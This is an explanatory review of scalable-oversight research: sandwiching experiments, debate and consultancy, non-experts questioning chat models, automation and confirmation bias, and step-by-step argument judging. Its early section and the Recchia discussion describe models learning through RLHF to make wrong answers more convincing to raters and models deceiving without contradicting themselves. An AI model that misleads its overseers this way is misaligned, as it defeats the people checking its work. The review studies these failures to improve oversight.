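# How non-experts can oversee AI on tasks beyond their own expertise

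## The problem and how it is tested

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that deals with supervising AI systems on work the supervisor could not do alone. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, defined it as supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task needs. An older definition, which *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) credits to Amodei and colleagues in 2016, concerns how to make a small amount of human oversight enough to train a model well.

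An overseer is the person who must accept, reject or score an AI system's work. A judge is an overseer who gives a verdict on a claim or chooses between two answers. A non-expert understands what the task asks for but lacks the knowledge, skill, time or access to do it unaided. An oversight protocol is a fixed procedure that an overseer follows to reach a judgement, usually with AI help.

### Why approval is a poor guide

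Developers train most chat models partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict the ratings, and the developer trains the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. This process rewards correctness only to the extent that the raters can recognize it.

Suppose a share p of a model's answers are right, and a judge approves right answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b. The approval rate is then pa + (1 − p)b. Training can raise this rate by making more answers right, which increases p, or by making wrong answers more convincing, which increases b. Approval rises with p at the rate a − b, so if the judge approves right and wrong answers equally often, making more answers right doesn't raise approval. Take invented values of p = 0.5, a = 0.8 and b = 0.4,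 which give an approval rate of 60%. Raising b to 0.65 lifts approval to 72.5% without making any more answers correct. To reach the same approval rate with b still at 0.4, the model would have to go from 50% correct to 81%.

Whether this happens in ordinary training is harder to establish. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write short programs in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They paid people to judge the outputs before and after training, allowing three minutes for each reading question and ten for each programming question. Across three set-ups (two reward models for reading, one for programming), approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points while correctness barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that people approved rose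 from 41.0% to 65.1% and from 46.7% to 70.2% in the two reading set-ups, and from 29.6% to 47.9% in programming.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reviewed the code behind those numbers in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the training software had cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the reading examples no longer contained enough to determine the answer. The reward model did not receive the passage at all. When they gave the full text to both the reward model and the model being trained, switched to a newer base model and let it reason before answering, accuracy in training rose from 49% to 72% and the misleading pattern disappeared. They repaired only one of the three set-ups and did not rerun the human study, so the refutation is partial, but the original effect sizes still look unreliable as a measure of what standard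 RLHF does.

A reward model without the passage is a judge who cannot tell right from wrong, and Chandna and colleagues accept that this creates a real incentive to mislead. But when they restored the cuts and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, and the pattern of reward rising while correctness fell did not return. How strongly a given model responds to the incentive therefore has to be tested.

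Asking the model to explain its answer is not enough either. An explanation can be plausible without describing how the model reached its answer, as Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) stress in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, so an overseer has to check what the explanation claims about the world. Using a second AI as the judge doesn't help much, because two models can agree with each other and both disagree with the specialists. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) reports that an off-the-shelf frontier model matched expert consensus far less well than a model calibrated to it, and that prompt engineering could not close the gap.

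Oversight research rests on the hope that checking work is often easier than producing it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference organiser who could not easily build a large schedule but can compare two entries in it. If the schedule must meet J requirements and the organiser checks one at random, the check will catch a faulty schedule with probability at least 1/J. But if there are 50 requirements and only one is violated, a single check finds the fault just 2% of the time, and the organiser must check 48 of the 50 to have a 95% chance of finding it. Checking is therefore easy only if something shows the overseer where to look, which is much of what an oversight protocol does.

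### Four gaps between overseer and task

Non-experts fall short in different ways, and experiments often use whichever shortfall is easiest to arrange.

The familiar problem is that the overseer lacks the knowledge to judge the model's answer. Someone without medical training cannot tell whether health advice is clinically sound, however carefully they read it. They can ask the model for the missing facts, but then they are relying on the same model they are trying to check.

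Supplying facts helps less when a person lacks a skill. Someone may know exactly what a program should do but be unable to read its code, and explaining a technical term won't teach them to program. Similarly, a fluent English speaker may have no way to judge a translation into French.

Even a capable person can have too little time to oversee a task well. Bowman and colleagues gave people five minutes to answer questions about a story of roughly 5,000 words, which would normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Wen and colleagues recruited programmers who were experienced in the language but had only ten minutes per program.

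An overseer may also lack access to the source material, as when the model has read a whole scientific paper and the person sees only the abstract. The person may still have the skill to do the task, and a single verified quotation can settle the question.

The last two gaps are convenient for experiments because researchers can close them whenever they want. Once they remove the time limit or hand over the text, ordinary readers can supply the correct answers cheaply. But the results may not apply to gaps in expertise, because a procedure that helps a hurried reader find the right paragraph may not help someone who wouldn't understand it.

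### Sandwiching

Testing an oversight protocol requires someone who knows the right answer and an overseer who doesn't. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, proposed choosing a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people but less capable than another, then seeing whether the weaker group can get the same performance from the model as the stronger group would. She called this sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between those of the two groups. In one of her examples, people who cannot code try to train a coding model as well as software engineers would.

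Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into an experimental design with three parties. The expert evaluators have the skills and knowledge to oversee the task, and their judgement is the upper bound on the supervision available. The model is "misaligned" in the sense that it has most of the ability the task needs but does not reliably apply it. A modest amount of good training data would bring out good performance, but simply asking does not. The non-expert participants understand the task and make an honest effort, but lack something crucial.

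The work runs in two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts try to align the model by any means the protocol allows, revising their approach until they are convinced that it performs well. Experts then examine the result and compare it with a model trained under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, researchers use this comparison to change the protocol, then repeat the inner loop with non-experts. They finish by determining whether any protocol of that type is good enough and, if none is, how often they fail and how harmful the failures would be.

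Experts may not help until each attempt is over, and Bowman and colleagues extend the ban to anything experts have already written. In their example, non-clinicians have to get a language model to give only appropriate medical advice without consulting a clinician or the medical literature. Although people today could ask a doctor, the experiment stands in for a future in which no doctor knows better than the model, so expert help during the attempt would make the test unrealistic. The rule also means the non-experts must decide for themselves when to stop. They need to be right and to have good grounds for thinking so, ideally on the first attempt, because outside the laboratory no experts will evaluate the result so that they can improve their method and try again.

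Few experiments meet the full specification. Bowman and colleagues relaxed it in two ways in their own first trial, a chat experiment with exam and reading questions. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and the researchers used an existing answer key instead of live experts. Most later experiments relax the specification in similar ways. An answer key is cheap and exact, but it limits the tests to questions that have one.

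There are two reasons to doubt how much sandwiching can achieve. First, people have faced the same problem for centuries without solving it. A business owner who knows no law, working with a lawyer who does not quite know what the owner wants, will usually end up with a worse contract than an owner who knows the law, even with goodwill on both sides. That is some evidence against a general solution, though a model, unlike a lawyer, will answer hundreds of questions at any hour and argue both sides on request. Second, the experts' answer can serve as the truth on a chemistry question, but on a moral or political question experts and non-experts may differ in values. If they do, "matching the experts" means adopting their opinions.

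### The protocols in brief

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AIs (or people) argue for opposing answers before a judge. The idea is that each side has a reason to expose the other's errors, so the judge only has to follow the dispute. Debate is also a demanding test because it pushes one side to make the best possible case for a wrong answer.

Consultancy is the usual comparison for debate. A judge questions a single adviser, who argues for an answer assigned by the experimenters. The assigned answer is wrong half the time, so a judge who always agrees with the adviser will score 50%.

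In open consultancy, the adviser chooses which answer to defend. This is closer to everyday use, where a model argues for whatever it has concluded. A judge who always agrees with the adviser will be right exactly as often as the adviser.

Amplification lets a person answer harder questions by handing subquestions to AI assistants and combining the replies. In 2018, Christiano and colleagues proposed training better assistants on the combined answers.

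Distillation trains one model to reproduce the output of a slower or larger system, in this case a person working with AI. The trained model then answers without the person, and it may also have learned the pair's mistakes.

### What a protocol has to beat

A protocol has to beat two baselines, the accuracy of the unaided person and the accuracy reached by always accepting the model's own answer. The second, called the model-alone baseline, matters more and is easy to leave out.

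Comparing people who use an oversight protocol with unaided people doesn't show whether they are overseeing the model or deferring to it, which means accepting its answers without an independent reason to think they are right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people answer 50 of 100 questions correctly on their own and 72 with the protocol, while the model alone answers 80 correctly. With the protocol, they kept 68 of the model's 80 right answers and corrected 4 of its 20 wrong ones. They gained 22 points over unaided people, but their oversight made the result 8 points worse than the model's own. If they had accepted every answer without reading it, they would have gained 30 points over unaided people.

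An overseer is more accurate than the model only if they correct more answers than they spoil. When the model is right 80% of the time, right answers outnumber wrong ones four to one, so an overseer who wrongly overturns 5% of the right answers must correct more than 20% of the wrong ones to come out ahead. At 95% accuracy the ratio is nineteen to one, and an overseer with the same 5% error rate must correct more than 95% of the wrong answers. Useful oversight is therefore harder to demonstrate with a better model, even if the overseer is no worse at it.

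The model-alone score also depends on how hard the experimenters try to get good answers from the model. In the 2022 chat experiment, the same model scored 57.2% on exam questions when simply asked, and 65.6% when it saw five worked examples and the researchers kept the best-rated of twenty attempts at reasoning. A protocol that beats the lower score may add nothing beyond what better prompting would achieve. Debate and assigned consultancy obscure the baseline in another way, because half of what the judge hears is false by design. A judge who scores 75% under these protocols does better than chance, but may still score well below what the same model would if asked the question directly.

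### When the model passes the experts

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), a set of science questions from 2023, was built for this kind of research. The human results support the "Google-proof" label. According to *All evaluations*, a catalogue by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, specialists with doctorates scored 65%, while skilled non-experts with web access scored 34%, little better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. This wide knowledge gap made GPQA nearly ideal for a sandwiching experiment in 2023.

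Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.3% in February 2026 on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 especially hard GPQA questions, according to Beebom's *Google's Latest Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Is a Benchmark Beast*. The human scores appear to come from a wider set of GPQA questions, so the comparison is loose, but specialists would still be behind even if they scored twenty points higher on the subset. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists GPQA Diamond under "Legacy Evaluations". In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* used newer science and reasoning sets to compare GPT-6.2 Astra with Claude Fable 5.2.

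Once the model outperforms the specialists, their judgments are no longer a reliable way to score a sandwiching experiment. If an expert and a model-assisted non-expert disagree, the expert may be the one who is wrong. An answer key can remain useful for a while longer, because a question's author may know the answer even when other specialists miss it. But by then the model-alone baseline leaves almost no room for improvement. At 94.3%, Gemini has about 187 of the 198 questions right and 11 wrong. An overseer who mistakenly overturned 11 correct answers would have to fix all 11 wrong ones to break even. Eleven questions are also too few to show whether a protocol works, and the key itself may be wrong about some of them.

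Researchers can recreate the gap between overseer and AI by using a weaker model or harder questions, hiding the source text from the judge, shortening the time, or ordering the model to defend wrong answers. These methods are sensible, but most of them create an artificial handicap, and the evidence they produce has to carry over to a real one. Some work has no answer key. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits that model with helping to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, whose answers nobody knew in advance. Researchers would first have to show that a protocol for overseeing such work is reliable on other tasks.

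## Questioning an unreliable assistant

In the simplest oversight protocol, the overseer asks a model anything they like in a chat window, then decides what to believe. Bowman and colleagues chose it for their first sandwiching experiment as an obvious starting point for better protocols to improve on. People using it outscored both the model and unaided people. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzes that experiment's data and reports two studies with questions that few participants could answer. In both studies, people who consulted a model did no better than if they had accepted all its answers.

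### The 2022 experiment

Bowman and colleagues used two sets of four-option questions. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) consists largely of practice exam questions, from high-school to professional level, many of which need specialist knowledge. QuALITY consists of questions about long stories, and participants had to answer them within five minutes.

The assistant was a language model with 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which developers had trained with human feedback to be helpful. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited five people for each task. Each person answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it or any other outside help.

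On MMLU, the assistant received only what the participant typed, while on QuALITY it also received the story at the start. A reset button cleared the assistant's memory of the conversation but left the text on the participant's screen. Participants chose an answer and one of five confidence levels, from 25% (a blind guess) to 100%. The interface then showed them the correct answer.

Accuracy, in percent, came out as follows:

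| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57 | 49 |
| Model alone, simply asked | 57 | 59 |
| Model alone, best method | 66 | 67 |
| Person with the model | 75 | 77 |
| Four people with the model, voting | 78 | 86 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90 | 94 |

The "best method" keeps the best-rated of twenty attempts at reasoning. People working with the assistant scored about ten points higher than this method on both tasks, MMLU and QuALITY. They still scored well below the expert estimates, though the MMLU estimate is only a guess at what a panel of specialists would score, and the QuALITY estimate comes from readers with no time limit.

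These are small samples. A score of 75% on 100 questions has a standard error of about four points for one person and somewhat less when four people answer the same questions. The lead over the model is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

### How people questioned it

The MMLU participants came to trust the assistant on facts and distrust it on arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Some asked for definitions and background before asking for help with the question itself, so that an early wrong answer would not sway them.

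One conversation that Bowman and colleagues picked at random shows the method. The participant had to identify the kind of legal provision in a deed that restricted how buyers could subdivide some farmland. They first described the deed, and the assistant called the provision a "restrictive covenant", which was not one of the answer options. The participant reset the conversation, asked what several of the options meant, and asked which of them would cover a limit on lot size. After another reset, they asked the full question. The assistant correctly answered "negative covenant" both times.

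Participants also presented each option as a separate true-or-false claim, resetting the conversation after each one. The assistant tended not to contradict itself within a conversation, so an early mistake often shaped its later replies. If it called two incompatible options true in separate conversations, the participant knew that at least one reply was wrong. Participants also asked it to work through problems step by step. It usually accepted corrections, which helped when the participant was right, but it also went along with participants' misunderstandings.

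On QuALITY, people asked the assistant for a quotation that contained the answer and then searched the story for it. Even when the assistant paraphrased, its answer often included a name or an object they could look up. Once they confirmed a fact, they built it into the next question, for example by asking why a character was absent from a party instead of whether he was there. The assistant was less useful on questions of interpretation, such as what a story's message was, where it tended to invent details.

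Finding a quotation in the story gives the reader evidence that doesn't depend on the assistant, whereas cross-examination only compares the assistant's claims with one another. Bowman and colleagues include an example in which cross-examination failed. The participant had to say which leadership style produced the most work in a 1939 experiment by Kurt Lewin and others, and reset the conversation between questions, as the tactic requires. The assistant ranked laissez-faire leadership last in one reply and called authoritarian leadership the least effective in another, so it was wrong at least once. The participant still chose democratic leadership, which one of the replies had put first.

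### Help that a real overseer would lack

Working with the assistant raised people's average confidence on MMLU from 54% to 80% and their accuracy from 57% to 75%, so they went from slightly underconfident to overconfident. The four participants' combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 MMLU questions, and about 16 of those answers were wrong. Bowman and colleagues cite such confident errors as one reason not to rely on the protocol when the stakes are high.

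The researchers also acknowledge that revealing the correct answers removed one of the main difficulties of oversight, which is judging without an answer key whether a method is reliable. They revealed the answers so that people could discover which tactics worked, and doubted that this taught anyone reusable facts, because the questions were so varied. Accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted work, but that comparison wouldn't show anything people learned in their first few questions.

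Feedback can change people's trust that quickly. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues had people discuss five reasoning questions with a chatbot that argued for an assigned answer. The chatbot was always right, right half the time or always wrong in the first four conversations, and the fifth tested how much people relied on it. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted the chatbot 67% of the time if it had been right and 21% if it had been wrong. Without the answers, a consistently wrong chatbot persuaded them 48% of the time and a consistently right one 38%. People evidently find it hard to tell a bad adviser from a good one by talking to it, although five conversations are far fewer than 100 and these chatbots were more extreme than Bowman's assistant.

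The 2022 averages also leave out one of the five participants on each task. Without help, one scored 84% on MMLU and the other 89% on QuALITY, both better than the model's best result. Including them would raise the unaided averages to about 63% on MMLU and 57% on QuALITY. Bowman and colleagues could not fully rule out cheating, but thought it more likely that one was very good at trivia and the other at speed-reading. Excluding them is reasonable because sandwiching needs participants who know less than the model, but it also makes the experiment less likely to show cases where the assistant does not help.

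Two further limitations concern the model. Multiple-choice questions are common on the web, so the assistant had already been trained on some examples of the task. It may also have contained information that it would not produce when asked directly, and the protocol had no other way to elicit it.

### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Recchia and colleagues found that, on MMLU, participants sent the assistant more messages when they ended up with a wrong answer (5.6 on average) than when they ended up with a right one (4.5). In a replication by the same researchers, the averages were 5.8 and 3.6. People who reset the conversation at least once were also less likely to be right. On QuALITY, the number of messages made no significant difference to whether participants were right.

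They suggest that many MMLU participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the assistant's answers on the rest. This could produce a large gain without anyone detecting an error by the assistant. But the data can't show how common this strategy was. People presumably ask the assistant more when a test question is hard, and they get hard questions wrong more often however well they investigate. Questioning the assistant could therefore have helped and still been associated with lower accuracy.

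This strategy could explain nearly all of the participants' improvement. Someone who knows the answers to 43 of 100 four-option questions and guesses blindly on the other 57 would get about 14 of the guesses right, for a total of 57, which matches the unaided score on MMLU. Suppose they instead took the assistant's answers on those 57 questions, and 57% were right, the same as its overall score when simply asked. That would give them about 32 correct answers on those questions and a total of about 75, almost exactly what Bowman's participants scored.

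The close match is partly luck. Real people have partial knowledge, and the questions they can't answer are probably harder than average for the assistant too. If it got only half of them right, the total would drop to between 71% and 72%, and a few points of the gain could come from skilful questioning. Even so, the strategy could account for most of the gain. The participants had knowledge to contribute, because the vote of four unaided people matched the model's best result of 66%.

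More generally, if a person knows a share k of the answers and the model is right on a share m of all questions, the pair will score k + (1 − k)m, provided the model does equally well on the questions the person knows and those they don't. The pair's lead over the model is then k(1 − m), so it shrinks in proportion to the model's error rate. With k fixed at 43%, the figures in percent or percentage points are:

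| Model alone | Person and model | Lead over the model | Lead if 5% of "known" answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 75.5 | 18.5 | 16.3 |
| 75 | 85.8 | 10.8 | 8.6 |
| 90 | 94.3 | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| 95 | 97.2 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| 99 | 99.4 | 0.4 | −1.7 |

Even this overstates the person's lead, because a better model will tend to know the same things the person does, and once it knows all of them the lead is zero.

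*Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026) compared assistants that search documents before answering, built on models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Working with a person helped the two smaller models more than the largest one, and people using the 8-billion model did as well as people using the 70-billion one.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, measured how much people could improve on the answers of GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. On 952 test questions from eight datasets, the model scored 68.9%, while a majority vote of unaided lay people scored 49.9%. The majority vote was right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe could reach about 78%. Choosing between them by their stated confidence gave 69.3%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. The model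 was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was a poor guide to when a person should overrule it.

### When the overseer does not know the answer

Recchia and colleagues designed their first study so that people could not do well by relying on what they already knew. They recruited 192 people online and gave each four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. The model's answer was right on three of each person's four questions. Participants knew it was right most of the time but not always, and they could not look anything up.

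Recchia and colleagues are inconsistent about which model participants talked to. They name GPT-4 (gpt-4-0613) when they introduce the study, but GPT-3.5 (gpt-3.5-turbo-0301) in the method section and an appendix, where they explain that they chose the four subjects because GPT-3.5 scored about 75% on them. GPT-3.5 is more likely to be right because that account is more detailed. GPT-4 is the model from their second study.

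Participants first estimated the probability that each option was correct. They then questioned the model, using tips based on the 2022 participants' tactics, and gave new estimates. They spent a median of about seven minutes on each question. Some knew they could earn a bonus if a model that imitated their questioning became more accurate, but this incentive had no significant effect on their answers.

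People answered 55% of the questions correctly before the conversation, barely better than a coin toss, and 71% afterwards. But the model alone scored 75%, and the difference was statistically significant.

The 192 participants answered 768 questions between them, and the model was right on 576 (75%) and wrong on 192. Participants reached the correct answer on 72 of the 192 questions the model got wrong. Their overall accuracy was 71%, four points below the model's, so they must also have answered incorrectly on about 100 of the 576 it got right. Tossing a coin would have given the correct answer on about 96 of the 192 questions the model got wrong, so where oversight was most needed, participants did worse after the conversation than if they had guessed.

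Questioning corrected about a fifth of the model's errors. In these 40 of the 72 rescues, participants caught the model in contradictions or pieced the right answer together from its replies. In another 20, the model argued for the correct answer, even though it had chosen the wrong one when the researchers asked it beforehand. The remaining 12 involved apparent slips in entering the answer, prior knowledge, an outside source or no useful information. Recchia and colleagues point out that cross-examination would fail against a model that was consistently mistaken, or one that could deceive without contradicting itself.

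Before the conversation began, half of the participants also read arguments the model had written for both answers, similar to a one-round debate. This was meant to make them consider the alternative before they settled on the model's view. Their final score was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but they did not improve significantly more. Only the group without the arguments scored significantly below the model.

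On the questions the model got wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate than the other group (p < 0.001). They were also less inclined to adopt the model's answer. The average change in their estimates would move someone from 50% to about 74% confidence in that answer, compared with 83% in the other group. The researchers had not planned the accuracy comparison in advance, so it needs repeating. Across all questions, however, the confidence estimates of people who read the arguments were less accurate. The other group mostly trusted the model, which was usually right.

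A similar aid did less well in the newer study by Xu and colleagues. On questions where GPT-5-mini was unsure, they showed people its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the model's first choice was right. When it was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. Participants tended to focus on the first suggestion and discount the second even when it was correct, so the order of the answers may matter.

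The later participants may have done so much worse than the 2022 participants because they lacked knowledge, but they also had less chance to learn the assistant's habits. They had four questions and no feedback, whereas the 2022 participants had a hundred questions and saw the right answer after each one. No experiment has yet varied these conditions separately.

### Two biases

Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is right and pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to look for, notice and remember information that supports what one already believes. In oversight, automation bias can lead to confirmation bias. Someone who expects the model to be right starts out believing its answer, then lets that belief shape how they interpret everything they find.

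A person who knows nothing about Lojban and hears that the model is usually right has good reason to believe it, so deference is not necessarily a bias. People err when they become more certain than the model's record justifies or treat weak evidence as support. In the first study, people's estimated probability that the model's answer was right rose from 53% to 81%, slightly above the 75% that its record justified.

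*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) gives an example of how assistance can mislead. Three people compared two replies to someone's concern without help, and all chose the one the answer key marked as right. Another three first saw smaller questions that Google's Gemini 3 Flash had written and answered, with every answer favouring the other reply. All three chose that one, and two of them were 75% confident. This is a single hand-picked case, but it shows how splitting a judgement into parts can make one error look like several independent reasons.

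### Online research

Recchia and colleagues then tested whether people would do better with more time and the chance to check the model's claims elsewhere. They recruited 106 English-speaking freelancers in the UK, who had already completed a short version of the task reliably, and gave them 48 two-option questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban. The researchers reworded the law and surgery questions so that a web search would not find the originals, and specialists confirmed the answers.

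For each question, participants estimated the probabilities, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and estimated again. They then spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI tools before giving a final estimate. Half the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. GPT-4 answered 36 of the 48 questions correctly.

Those who received the research questions scored 73%, and the others scored 74%. The difference was not significant, and neither group beat the model's 75%. A separate group of ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answer also scored 73%. Two of them got 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main study, while another two got 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to say much about the average, but there was clearly room to do better than the model.

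The research questions may have made matters slightly worse. They did not reduce how far people moved towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong, but people who had them moved less towards its answer when it was right. Specialists judged only 28 of the 72 research questions for the 12 items GPT-4 got wrong likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. The first 67 participants did significantly worse with the research questions than without them. The remaining 39, who could earn $15 for each correct answer, did not do significantly worse, though a difference would also have been harder to detect in this smaller group.

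More worryingly, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching online than just after reading it, even when it was wrong. The same thing happened among participants who stood to earn money for correct answers. Good research should, on average, lower confidence in false claims, because it turns up evidence that separates them from true ones.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any part of the model's argument. One of their Lojban questions shows how this could happen. Both candidate translations began with the same words, and one of GPT-4's research questions was whether those words meant "At the funeral, I". Confirming this verifies one of the model's claims but doesn't show which translation is better.

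Confirmation bias is a plausible explanation, but the study does not isolate it. Search results may also mislead beginners on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, in which case people would have moved towards the wrong answer without seeing the model's. Results from the ten people who worked without AI could help settle this, but Recchia and colleagues report only their overall accuracy. A direct test would compare people who had and had not seen the model's answers, using only the questions it got wrong.

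Hiding the answer might not remove the bias. Recchia and colleagues warn that overseers can often guess what a model would claim. For example, if a laboratory asks someone to check whether its new system is trustworthy, that person may expect the answer to be yes before starting.

### When people add something

The two papers suggest that people can improve on a model's answers by talking to it only if they also have knowledge of their own or evidence they can judge. In 2022, people with the assistant beat both baselines when they had their own knowledge or a text to search. In the first 2025 study they had neither, and their accuracy rose by 16 points but ended up below the model's. Web access didn't close the gap in the second study, because people also need to recognise which evidence is relevant to the question.

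A person can be useful without being better than the model. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested people reviewing court documents in cases where a creditor or other claimant may win because the defendant has not responded. Unaided reviewers were less accurate than the AI assistant on every requirement they checked, but reviewers who used the assistant were generally more accurate than either. They sometimes followed its mistakes, but they lost less accuracy this way than they gained by accepting its correct recommendations on points they would otherwise have missed. It presumably helped that they could check its recommendations against the documents, much as the QuALITY participants could look for a quotation.

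Expertise alone does not guarantee that people will improve on an AI's answers. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), experienced tutors and people with no tutoring experience made teaching decisions with AI advice, and in most conditions both groups were less accurate than the AI alone, which was right 80% of the time. The novices trusted the AI more, so they were more accurate overall but more often misled when it was wrong. Both groups were more likely to accept the AI's suggestions, right or wrong, when it gave written reasons. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports the same trade-off in fact-checking, where some kinds of assistance helped most when they were right but did the most harm when they were wrong, and brought no overall gain.

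Trusting the model too little can be a more common mistake than trusting it too much. In the question-answering experiments in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people passed up useful AI help on 3.9% of opportunities and followed misleading help on 1.7%. Warning overseers to be more sceptical could therefore make their judgements worse.

People might still be able to learn to question a model well and then do so without an answer key. Bowman and colleagues proposed letting participants practise on a different task before the main test. Recchia and colleagues passed on earlier participants' tactics as written tips, a much weaker form of training. A fuller test would give people many practice questions with feedback, then move them to a subject they don't know and stop revealing the answers.

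## Judging an argument one step at a time: the film review experiment

Someone who questions a model in a chat has to follow the whole subject, and people without relevant knowledge tend to defer to the model. In factored evaluation, each person has much less to follow. Someone who knows the source material lays out an argument in small steps, and each judge sees only one step and none of the source. A fixed rule then combines the judgements into a verdict. If this worked well enough, people could check arguments too long or specialised for any one of them to follow.

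Ought, a non-profit research organisation, tried judging arguments about film reviews one step at a time in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). Its founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, explained in a talk that the motive was a gap in training methods. Developers know how to train a system when they have a clear metric or can easily give feedback, but they have neither option for a question such as whether to have a medical procedure. People played every role in the experiment, with no AI involved, and the judges' only disadvantage was that they hadn't read the review.

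### From review to verdict

In each trial, one person became the "expert" by reading the whole of a randomly chosen Roger Ebert film review. The expert wrote a claim about the review, called the root claim, that they were at least 90% sure was true in some trials and false in others. Ought treated this opinion as the correct answer. The expert then built a case for the claim, even if it was false, from subclaims and supporting quotations. A second expert added rebuttals, which were quotations chosen to undermine a step.

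In one of these trees, which Ought gives in simplified wording, the root claim is that the reviewer is glad the film's political statement reached the world although China had banned the film. It has four subclaims:

1. The reviewer emphasizes the film's political statements about how to interpret Chinese history.
2. The reviewer emphasizes its criticism of Chinese communism.
3. The reviewer describes its politically charged reception.
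4. The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

This makes five steps to judge. For each of the first four, judges see one subclaim with its quotations and rebuttals, and estimate how likely the subclaim is to be true. For the fifth, they see the root claim, the subclaims and any rebuttals, and estimate how likely the root claim is to be true, assuming that all four subclaims are, so they judge only the inference from the subclaims to the root claim.

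The root claim is false. The reviewer was excited that people would see the film's artistic treatment of history, but the fourth subclaim is only that the film is spreading. The error is therefore in the fifth step, which the judges missed.

Ought combined the steps by a weakest-link rule, which accepts the root claim only if every step looks valid. If the judges had spotted the leap in the fifth step, the rule would have rejected the root claim, however strong the four subclaims were.

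At least four people judged each step, and they often disagreed, so Ought also needed a rule for combining their estimates. The rule took a chosen percentile of the estimates and passed the step if that figure was above a chosen threshold. A low percentile lets the most sceptical judges fail a step almost on their own. Suppose four judges answer 30%, 60%, 80% and 90%, and the threshold is 50%. The 25th percentile, interpolating between the two lowest answers, is 52.5%, so the step passes. The 1st percentile is about 31%, so the step would fail if Ought used that instead.

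### Results at three depths

Ought made three versions of each tree. At depth 0, judges saw only the root claim. At depth 1, they also saw quotations for and against it. At depth 2, the expert put subclaims between the root claim and the quotations. The main analysis covers 49 trees, 24 with true root claims and 25 with false ones, and 2,722 judgements. Of these judgements, 1,552 concerned the 207 steps of the depth-2 trees, which had an average of 4.2 steps each.

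The depth-0 version tested whether people could guess the answers without evidence, and they couldn't. Their median estimate was 50% for true and false claims alike, and when they had to choose, they were right on 20 of 51 claims.

Ought cared most about precision, the share of accepted claims that are true, because accepting a false claim is the worse mistake. For each depth, Ought looked for the percentile and threshold that gave the highest recall, the share of true claims that the procedure accepts, while keeping precision above 80%. The figures for depths 0 and 1 include all 51 trees.

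| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 72nd | 30th | 1st |
| Threshold | 59% | 69% | 23% |
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Recall | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.42 |

The precision of 0.91 at depth 2 is based on 11 accepted claims, and Ought chose the settings after seeing the data. Searching for settings this way can make a procedure look better than it is. At depth 0, the judges had no evidence, yet the search still found a setting with perfect precision and 55% accuracy, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim.

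Other settings give quite different results at depth 2:

| Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The two best settings use the 1st percentile, which is almost the same as the lowest estimate when each step has seven or eight judges. Each depth-2 tree received about 32 judgements on average, and a single very low one could make the tree fail. A true claim was therefore more likely to fail if more people judged it, and Ought did not hold the number of judges constant.

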